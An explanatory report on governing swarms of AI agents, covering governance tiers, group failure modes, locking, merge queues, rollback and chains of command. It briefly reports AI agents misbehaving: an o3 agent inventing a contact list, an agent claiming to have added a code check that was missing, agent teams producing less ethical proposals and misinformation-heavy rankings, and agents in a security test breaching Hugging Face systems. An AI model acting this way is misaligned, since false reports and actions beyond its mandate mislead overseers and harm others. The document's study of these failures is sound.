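# Governing agent swarms: how conflicts are settled, rules enforced and owners kept in charge

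## What an agent swarm is and why governing each agent is not enough

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents, often a large one, working at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts through tools (running a command, editing a file, sending a message), and uses the result to plan the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new prompt after each answer, an agent continues without one.

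Suppose a company that runs a web shop wants a new login system. An engineer gives the job to an agent, which splits it into a database part, a login page and a set of tests, starts another agent for each part, and combines their results. The agent that splits the work is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are sub-agents. Delegation is passing on part of a task with limited authority to carry it out. Escalation is handing a decision back up to the orchestrator or the engineer. The agents' shared environment is the codebase, test server, ticket system and passwords they have in common. The company is the owner because the agents act on its behalf and it is accountable for what they do. Two sub-agents are in conflict if they rewrite the same file in incompatible ways or follow instructions that cannot both be met.

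The sub-agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, so a shared file links agents just as an email does. A swarm can therefore form without anyone designing it. If a second engineer sets agents to work on the shop's payment page, in the same codebase, the two groups are one swarm even though neither orchestrator has any record of the other. The members of a swarm can also be identical, since one set of instructions can run as fifty separate instances, each with its own context (the text the model processes as it works).

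### A framework for governing groups of agents

Reid and his co-authors work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote their report for the Australian government. The Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026 as its first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. The framework sorts deployments by the minimum governance shared by any two agents that interact.

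In the first of its three tiers, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can log, restrict or stop any of them. The login project belongs here. In the second, federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, and each controls only its own. In the third, open environments, no central body governs, so it is sensible to distrust unknown agents by default. A company's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy, not on its technical skill, and the company can misjudge which tier it is in. A customer-service agent designed for human customers seems to belong in the first tier, but it no longer does once a customer sends an agent instead.

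Reid and colleagues then identify four practices that become harder once agents interact. Attribution means assigning responsibility for an outcome to the agents and owners whose actions produced it. With one agent this is a matter of keeping records, but with four the records may be scattered across four contexts. Sometimes no single step is at fault, as when the login page broke because of a combination of changes that were each reasonable. Authorisation means ensuring that every agent acts with a mandate from its owner. Sub-agents complicate this because each needs its own permissions, normally a subset of its parent's, and somebody has to manage them for as long as it runs.

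Oversight requires the responsible humans to be able to see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in. More agents produce more actions to review, and the reasoning behind a single decision may be spread across several agents. Evaluation, the fourth practice, means establishing that the system is fit for its purpose, before and during deployment. The company could test its database agent, page agent and test-writing agent separately, pass all three, and still know little about how they behave together.

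The framework also classifies controls by where they act on the path from a risky condition to a harm. Suppose the database agent describes its changes to the page agent in a free-form note. The note is a risk factor, the page agent misreading it is the failure, and customers being locked out of their accounts is the consequence. A prevention control acts before the failure, for example by replacing the note with a fixed form that has required fields. A recovery control limits the damage afterwards, for instance by restoring the last working version. Assurance activities check whether those two work, perhaps by planting a known fault to see if anything catches it. Foundational controls are the infrastructure the others depend on, such as a distinct identity for each agent and a common log. Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls and leave the choice to the organisation, since a failure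 rate that is tolerable in a meeting scheduler may be intolerable in a claims system. The framework helps organise the problem, but it does not measure how much protection a given control provides.

### Why the group differs from its members

Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states the central claim: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The 2026 report gives three reasons. First, some kinds of failure arise only when agents interact. Second, group failures do not break down into individual failures, so governance has to cover the whole system. Third, one agent's mistakes can spread to others and grow as they spread.

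An episode from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, shows this at small scale. Agents built on several companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. An agent running on Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A check on o3 alone might have caught the invention, but a check on the second agent would have found only an empty file, which was harmless in itself. The four-day search resulted from how the agents behaved as a group.

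The research that Reid and colleagues cite suggests that other agents cannot be relied on to correct such errors. Barrak studied a pipeline in which one agent planned, a second executed and a third criticised. A flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two of them both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The AI Village team already included models from different companies.

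Human organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect people, and some of their methods carry over well to agents because they don't depend on the worker being human. A company can give each agent only the permissions its role needs. It can separate duties, so that the agent that writes a change to the payment code never approves it. It can also keep an audit trail and vet the suppliers of its agents as it vets other suppliers.

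Deterrence does not carry over from employees to agents. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit restrains employees because they will still be around to suffer it, whereas an agent instance may exist for ten minutes. An agent can still be removed, but the Village banned o3 only after months of invented information. Escalation at human pace also fails, because errors can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can answer the first query, and a reviewer facing hundreds of requests soon approves them by reflex. Reid and colleagues add that a flaw in one set of instructions appears in every instance at once, which has no real counterpart in a workforce of separate people.

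### An experiment with teams of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

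Ten tasks were set in a consultancy. Each took its theme from a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a bank asks how to raise its lending profits by 25% and remarks that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. For a fair comparison, the single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate the discussion. The other two tasks were software projects, in which a manager agent divided the work and coding agents approved each other's contributions. One team built a news recommender that could win more views by promoting false stories. The other built a treatment policy for intensive-care patients with possible sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

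Language models gave each proposal two grades from 1 to 7, one for business value and one for ethics. The ethics rubric was adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the software and measured the results. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but lower on ethics. Across the consultancy tasks, the single agent led by 2.92 points on ethics. Some of that lead came from refusals, which earned top marks and were more common among single agents. When the researchers excluded every refusal, the single agent still led by 2.27 points.

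Human raters also scored single agents higher than teams, with averages of 0.72 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so it is unknown how much the raters would have agreed with one another.

One pair of runs on the news task produced an extreme result. The single agent's recommender filled 20% of its top fifty places with misinformation and drew 2.7 million views, while the team's filled 88% and drew 4.1 million. Both failed the specification, which allowed less than 5% misinformation. Different agents on the team had written the documentation, which stated the aim of minimising misinformation, and the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. This looks more like a bug than a decision to sacrifice truth for traffic, but readers would be no better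 off either way. Averaged over all the runs, the team's ethics penalty on this task was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. Dividing the task narrowed what each agent considered. An agent asked only for financial projections produced them, and any constraint missing from its instructions tended to be lost. Objections also failed to spread from one agent to the others. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns got no reply, and the others then left them off later emails. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent reviewing it approved, although it had itself written a more balanced algorithm. The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure.

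The ethics penalty for working as a team depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy (on a scale from 0 to 1) and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to that of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini often could not format their emails.

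All five models are from 2025, and better training may close more of the gap. I don't think the study proves that teams of agents behave badly.

It does show that a clean result for one agent won't always hold for a team running on the same model, and that an owner has to test the team to find out.

### How many agents, and where

As of mid-2026, most companies had barely faced the question. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found that companies used agents in two ways. Internal agents helped staff with work that a person or a program could check, such as code, research and scheduling. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits, and extracted data from documents or answered queries from a handbook. Some of these systems had several stages, but one agent typically handed the whole case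 to the next, and often only one was active at a time.

Deliberate coordination between agents was rare except in coding, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents serving different employees could also run into each other by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The report thanks ten people for these consultations, so this is an informed impression, not a survey. It fits with how Anthropic sorts user sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, into nine kinds of work, one of which is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines.

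*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a November event where engineers showed how they run large numbers of coding agents, with a shared specification that the agents can edit and specialist roles modelled on a company. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* reports that some organisations had thousands of agents by the end of the year, though agents working on unconnected jobs are not a swarm, however many there are.

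The laboratories have gone much further. In late September, Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* recounts that two months earlier, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

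Adding agents to a swarm does not reliably improve its results. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from the available experiments that extra agents mainly add speed and that their help with harder problems falls off fast, while conceding that the data are thin. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a test that suggests how effort can be wasted. Fifty agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the video game, and four of them spent eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said it reminded them of working with coding agents.

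Davenport would ban large swarms altogether because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That number is his own judgement, not a measurement, but even if the real limit is a hundred times higher, nobody was following what each of those 10,000 agents did.

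## Conflicts over shared work: locks, separate copies and merge queues

If no person can follow every agent in a swarm, software has to stop the agents from destroying one another's work. Suppose two of the web shop's agents open the same file. One speeds up a function at the top, the other fixes a bug at the bottom, and each then saves the whole file. If the agent fixing the bug saves second, it overwrites the faster function with the old version. Database engineers call this a lost update. A stale read occurs when, for example, the login agent reads the name of a function, another agent renames the function, and the login agent then writes code that calls it by the old name.

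Databases have dealt with both problems for decades. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent communication failures between agents are problems of this kind, made worse by timing. A tool finishes in milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it, and anything it read can change in the meantime. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten workloads in which agents compete for the same data and settings. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

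Agents can avoid conflicts over shared work in four main ways. Each agent can own a part of the work, lock whatever it is using, act freely and check for conflicts before saving, or work in a separate copy that software later merges with the others. Most real systems mix these methods.

### How often agents collide

Say the shop's codebase has 200 files and each agent edits five, chosen at random. Once one agent has chosen, a second agent avoids it only if all five of its own files come from the remaining 195. The chance of that is

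(195 × 194 × 193 × 192 × 191) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.88

so two agents collide about 12% of the time. That may be tolerable for two agents, but n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, of which about 23 should collide. Forty agents form 780 pairs, and about 94 should collide. Collisions grow roughly with the square of the number of agents, while the amount of work done at best doubles when the agents double.

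Dividing the files helps less than one might expect until the division is complete. In the table, 20 agents and 200 files are split evenly into areas. Each agent still edits five files, all within its assigned area.

| Areas | In each area | Pairs that can collide | Chance for each pair | Expected colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 agents, 200 files | 190 | 12% | 23 |
| 4 | 5 agents, 50 files | 40 | 42% | 17 |
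| 10 | 2 agents, 20 files | 10 | 81% | 8 |
| 20 | 1 agent, 10 files | 0 | none | 0 |

With four areas, far fewer pairs can meet, but the agents in each pair now share a much smaller space.

Almost all real agents edit certain files, which makes collisions more likely than if they chose files at random, but two edits to one file often combine without trouble if they affect different lines. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured how often agents' changes conflict in practice by trying to merge pairs of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code. The study used one pair from each project, and both pull requests in a pair were written by agents and open at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same product (OpenAI's Codex, for example) and 41.7% of pairs written by two different products. Only 115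 of the different-product pairs were testable, and the study doesn't establish why they conflicted more often.

In about 27% of the reported conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in another 15% both had created the same new file with different contents.

### Dividing the work

Under exclusive ownership, an orchestrator splits the job into parts and gives each part to one agent, and software blocks agents from writing outside their own parts. Agents don't have to wait for each other, and there is nothing to merge. But the split requires knowing beforehand which files each task will need, and agents often discover that only as they work. A change that crosses a boundary then needs two owners.

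Tasks also depend on one another, so their order matters as well as how they are divided. Yang and colleagues cite results for CodeR, a system that records which tasks must wait for others. It resolved 22% of its problems with that record and 10% without it.

Ownership restricts what agents write but not what they read, so it doesn't prevent stale reads. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this on Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's software across many machines. A faulty update had left several services on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair them all, while another had to prepare a trial copy of one service to test on a small share of customers. The second agent read the service's version number before the repair, so its copy used the bad version. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the copy existed, so it missed the copy. Neither agent wrote to anything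 the other owned, and both reported success, but the bad version was still waiting to go live.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version. Database engineers use this comparison as their test of correctness, which they call serializability. Agents working at the same time should produce the same result as if they had worked one after another, in some order.

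### Locks and deadlock

A lock reserves a shared resource for one agent at a time. The agent requests the lock, waits if another agent holds it, makes its change and releases it. This works well in databases, where most locks last milliseconds, but an agent that holds a lock while it thinks can delay other agents for minutes.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a trial of locks at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Agents of equal status chose their own tasks from a shared file, which they had to lock before claiming a task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Others crashed while holding it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later and fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that giving the agents more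 instructions didn't help.

A month after Cursor's first account, Anthropic published a project in which locks did work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that managed the code's versions, forced the second to pick another. The most likely reason locks worked better here is that each task had its own lock and a refused agent moved on, whereas every Cursor agent needed the same file.

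A lock goes stale when its holder crashes or forgets to release it. The usual remedy is a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it. But if a lease expires while a slow agent is still working, a second agent can take the lock before the first has finished writing. The system is safe only if software checks the lease at each write and rejects writes from any agent whose lease has expired.

Agents can deadlock when each holds a lock that another needs. For example, the login agent holds the user file and waits for the payment file, while the payment agent holds the payment file and waits for the user file, and neither releases its file. Lyu and colleagues tested a standard method in which each agent keeps every lock until its whole task is complete. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have by taking turns.

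In the standard puzzle about deadlock, devised by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody eats. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the five seats to agents running on the same model. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and on each turn all five decided at the same time whether to take a fork, put their forks down or wait.

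GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%, though the sample is too small to distinguish GPT-5.2's result from theirs. Identical agents with identical instructions tend to make the same move, which is the worst thing they can do in this test. The test is strict, since it counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even if an agent would have put one down on the next turn.

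The researchers then told agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst, to take the right fork first if they were in even-numbered seats and the left if they were in odd-numbered seats. None of the 20 runs deadlocked. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought deadlocks to zero, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model, while the fork rule needed only an extra sentence of instructions. One round of discussion barely helped, with deadlock in 87% of runs. Neither fix is guaranteed to prevent deadlock, since 20 runs without one are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

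The equivalent for files is a rule that every agent takes its locks in alphabetical order. Deadlock requires a circle of waiting agents, and in any such circle at least one agent must hold a later file while waiting for an earlier one, which the rule forbids. The rule works reliably when the software that hands out the locks enforces it. However, an agent that discovers late that it needs an earlier file has to release its locks and start again.

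A swarm can avoid deadlock and still get nothing done. When the philosophers took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 60% of the time, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) gives the same puzzle to agents that act through tools. Under its scoring, a group that never eats can still earn a reward of 1.0 if it avoids both deadlock and the penalty for idling. Owners who monitor a swarm therefore need to count finished work as well as deadlocks.

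### Acting first and checking later

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. Software records the version of everything an agent reads. When the agent tries to commit its change, or save it to the shared state, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If nothing has, the software accepts the change. Otherwise it discards the change, and the agent starts again from the current version. Because agents hold no locks, an agent that crashes doesn't block the others.

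The drawback is repeated work, which increases quickly. In the earlier example of 20 agents and 200 files, if the other 19 agents each commit once while one is working, the chance that none of them touched its five files is 0.88 to the power of 19, or about 9%. At that rate, the agent would need eleven attempts on average. Agents also read many more files than they edit, so a check on everything they read fails even more often. Long tasks are affected most, and a large reorganisation of the code could retry forever if small edits keep being committed first.

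In tests by Lyu and colleagues, this method discarded an agent's work 0.95 times per trial on average. The agents were slower than if they had taken turns, and they used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

Cursor switched to optimistic checks after its locks failed. Lin found the checks simpler and sturdier than the locks, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress. He attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for difficult work. The checks probably made the problem worse, because they reject large changes most often.

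Lyu and colleagues propose a gentler version, CoAgent, in which the software notifies an agent of a change and the agent decides whether it matters. If another agent has only added a line to a log, there is nothing to redo. If the change matters, the agent repairs only the steps that depended on the old information. In the Kubernetes case, it would correct the version number in the trial copy and leave the rest alone.

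Notices can also cause an endless loop. Suppose one agent has to set the members' discount to half the public discount, and another has to set the public discount to half the members' discount. Each change makes the other agent recalculate. CoAgent therefore ranks the agents at the start and sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets the members' discount once, the second sets the public discount to half of that, and both are finished.

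Compared with taking turns, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast on the ten workloads, used 1.15 times as many tokens and came within 5% on correctness. These are the developers' own figures, from tasks they chose because they involved conflict. The design also depends on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials with a cheap model, an agent misjudged whether a notice was relevant.

An optimistic check can only cover reads that the software can observe. This limits the guarantees of *S-Bus* (2026), which applies such checks to plans and notes that agents share as ordinary text. According to the paper, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building teams of agents, have no rules about who may write to such text, so one agent can overwrite another's notes without warning.

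### Separate copies and merge queues

Most coding swarms give each agent its own copy of the code, where it can edit and test without affecting the others. When the agent finishes, it submits its change to a merge queue. The queue's software takes one change at a time, combines it with the newest shared version and tests the result, because changes that work separately can fail when combined. If the tests pass, the result becomes the new shared version. If they fail, or if git can't combine the change with the shared version, the change goes back to the agent.

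Yang and colleagues cite figures for CAID, a system that gives agents separate copies of the work and checks their changes when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them. A single agent scored 57.2%, so using several agents helped only when each had its own copy.

In *Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026), Bernstein, a software developer, describes ordering and merging agents' work by hand instead of using a merge queue. He had ten agents each build one feature in a separate copy of the code, and merged each feature only after anything it depended on. The release came to about 12,000 lines, and he had to fix three conflicts. The account covers one afternoon's work by someone who knew the code, so it provides little basis for generalising.

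A separate copy of the code becomes outdated as the shared version changes. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), Ogenrwot and Businge simulated merging agents' pull requests into their target branches, and 27.67% conflicted. Merging more often gives the versions less time to diverge.

A clean merge can still produce broken software. Xu and colleagues distinguish conflicts in the text, which git detects, from two kinds that it misses. In a build conflict, the merged code won't compile. This can happen when one agent adds a required input to a function and another writes a call without it. In a semantic conflict, the code runs but behaves wrongly because the changes are incompatible. For example, one agent might change the shop's prices from dollars to cents while another adds a shipping fee of 5, meaning dollars. They edit different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict, and customers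 pay five cents for shipping. Only a test that covers both changes would reveal the error. The conflict rates of 19.8% and 41.7% count only conflicts in the text, so the true rates are higher.

The queue can also become a bottleneck. If the tests take ten minutes and changes go through one at a time, the queue accepts at most six an hour. Testing several changes together is faster, but if the tests fail, somebody has to find out which change caused the failure.

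Cursor had this problem with its final design, which it used to build a web browser. A planner agent divides the project into tasks and can start other planners for parts of it. Workers each complete one task in their own copy and report back to the planner that requested it, without ever talking to one another. At first an integrator agent had to approve and merge everything, but with hundreds of workers it held up the whole system, and Lin removed it. The swarm then peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, so a queue handling one commit at a time would have had about 3.6 seconds for each.

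Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. When he did, one small mistake halted all the agents, and many of them got in one another's way rushing to fix it. He instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, and suggests having an agent clean up a snapshot of the code before each release. This is reasonable for a research browser not meant for outside use, but it would be reckless for the web shop's payment page.

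Carlini's compiler project had neither a queue nor an orchestrator. Each agent pulled the newest code into its copy, merged it with its own work and sent the result back. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to block commits that broke existing features.

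The project stalled when the agents tried to compile Linux, a single enormous job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Working in separate copies had kept the agents from interfering with one another as they worked, but it didn't stop them from duplicating work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an established compiler and giving the new one only a random selection of files. The agents then found different bugs. After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build Linux.

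### Whether agents can settle it by talking

Two agents with separate copies could prevent contradictions by discussing their plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. Each task has two compatible features that involve overlapping code. For example, one might change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same step.

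Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the code, but could message the other at any time. When both had finished, the researchers merged their code, using a small model to resolve conflicts over things like indentation, and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered success from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

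Khatua and colleagues report in the later conference version that human pairs under the same constraints solved nine tasks out of ten, while agents solved three. This suggests that splitting a job between two parties doesn't by itself explain the agents' poor results. Weak programming doesn't explain them either, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

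Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts, especially when an agent sent a plan at the very start. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a plan and 51.5% of those that didn't. But messages made no significant difference to whether the finished code worked. The agents tended to agree on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines perfectly but never discussed what values their code should use.

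To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had said it would. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner couldn't tell, because it couldn't see the other copy. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as a direct question that got no answer. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents exchange things a partner can verify, such as the exact definition of a shared function.

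These results seem inconsistent with the success of swarms that build browsers and compilers. CooperBench used slightly older models than the Cursor and Anthropic projects, but its procedure also differed. It merges the agents' work once, at the end, and neither agent can see or repair the result. Carlini's agents merged after every task and ran tests, so they could find and fix contradictions as they worked. CooperBench also had a stricter standard, under which a pair failed if a single test failed, while Cursor's browser could still contain errors. Frequent merging and good tests would probably help owners more than encouraging agents to talk.

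### Undoing half-finished work

An agent can fail halfway through a task, after changing the shop's database but before changing the page that reads it. Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state. If the agent was working in its own copy, rollback only requires deleting the copy. It is harder after a merge, because other agents may have built on the change, and removing it can break their work.

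Nobody can copy a live payment service or a running cluster and merge it back later, so undoing a change there takes a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Engineers call a series of steps, each with its own compensating action, a saga. If the fourth step fails, the software cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

The compensating action has to be prepared before the change is made, because once an agent has deleted a database, the information needed to rebuild it is gone. CoAgent therefore requires every tool that changes something to have three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need (such as a copy of the database), the second makes the change, and the third reverses it.

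When several agents have changed the same thing, the software must undo their changes in the right order. Suppose the shop has 30 lamps in stock. One agent records a delivery of 10 and another then records a delivery of 5, making 45. If the first delivery was a mistake, restoring the saved figure of 30 would also erase the second. The software has to undo the 5, undo the 10 and then add the 5 again, leaving 35.

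This protects only actions that agents take through tools with a prepared undo, so an agent with unrestricted access to the command line can get around it, even by accident. Reversing a change to the records also can't reverse what people did in the meantime, such as buying the lamp after seeing a wrong price.

Some actions cannot be undone, and Lyu and colleagues give sending an email and making a payment as examples. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still been charged. CoAgent blocks such actions until every agent ranked earlier has finished, then tells the waiting agent that it may proceed. The swarm loses some speed, but only at that point. In the web shop, an agent could write 400 order confirmations while the others were still correcting prices, and send them once the prices were final. The delay keeps a later correction from making the emails wrong, though an agent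 can still write a wrong email from correct prices.

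## Conflicting goals and instructions: who decides

Locks and merge queues settle which agent acts first, but not whose goal should take priority. Suppose the web shop's finance team tells a purchasing agent to buy lamps as cheaply as possible, and its legal team tells a compliance agent to keep one supplier out of the shop because of safety complaints. That supplier is the cheapest. If the agents take turns, each following its instructions, the purchasing agent places the order, the compliance agent cancels it, and the purchasing agent places it again.

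Some conflicts like this disappear once somebody combines the two instructions. "Buy at the lowest price from any supplier not on this list" would satisfy both teams. Conflicts are harder to settle when following one instruction means breaking the other, for instance if only the banned supplier can deliver before Christmas.

### A fixed order of authority

The simplest rule is to rank the sources of instructions in advance and follow the higher-ranked one when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes such a ranking, called the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command determines which instructions apply when they can come from OpenAI, from developers (businesses that build products on its models) and from users. If the shop, as developer, has banned a supplier, the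 ban stands even when an employee, as user, asks for that supplier's lamps.

The first version of the document also ranked tools, the programs that a model calls. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, gives the ranking as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, tool. By default, the model had to treat any instructions inside tool outputs, attached files or quoted text as information rather than commands. In a swarm, a sub-agent's report usually reaches its orchestrator as the output of a tool, so if the report contains the line "now approve the order", the orchestrator does not have to obey it. The orchestrator's message to the sub-agent usually arrives where a developer's or user's message would, so it does carry authority.

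*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes similar roles for Anthropic's models. Claude should act on instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, operators (Anthropic's term for developers) and users. An agent can be an operator or user, just as a person can. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back counts as information rather than instructions. An agent outside these roles, such as a supplier's sales agent, can make requests but can't give Claude orders.

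So under either document, an orchestrator has about as much authority over its sub-agents as a business or user has over the model. It can assign work, redirect it or call it off, but it can't lift limits set by the company that made the model. It also shouldn't be able to grant a permission that its owner withheld.

However, the chain of command doesn't settle the dispute over the lamps. Both instructions come from the shop, so they have the same rank, and neither agent has received the other's. The shop has to add its own ranking, such as legal over finance on any question about suppliers, and give it to every agent concerned. Such a ranking doesn't work when the agents have different owners. If the shop shares a warehouse with a furniture seller, and each company's agent claims the last space on tonight's van, neither company outranks the other, so the two companies have to agree on whose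 claim takes priority.

### Rulings by an orchestrator

An orchestrator that receives both instructions can weigh them case by case. It might tell the purchasing agent to buy 40 lamps from a more expensive supplier and look for savings on packaging instead. But it also adds a step to the work, and if it makes a wrong decision, every agent below it acts on the mistake.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the benefits and drawbacks of central coordination. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the results over several rounds. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until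 they reached a consensus or ran out of rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let sub-agents message one another. The study covered nine models and six sets of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for every structure.

The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and of a centralised team.

| Tasks | One agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
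|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft crafting tasks don't split this way. A single agent looked up a recipe, laid out the materials and crafted the item. When an orchestrator assigned the work to a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did any necessary work. Teams that debated did better than centrally coordinated ones on web research (a gain of 9.2% over a single agent) and office work (5.6%), but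 all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent at planning.

Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, drawn from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not ratios of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53% of tasks, independent agents 63%, and centralised teams, which are led by an orchestrator, 54%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, while centralised teams failed at almost the same rate as single agents. The amplification scores did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

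Orchestrators did catch some kinds of mistake. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% in centralised teams and 16.8% among independent agents, and failures to use information established earlier fell from 24.1% to 8.3%. But a centralised team took about 28 turns, compared with seven for a single agent and 44 for a hybrid team.

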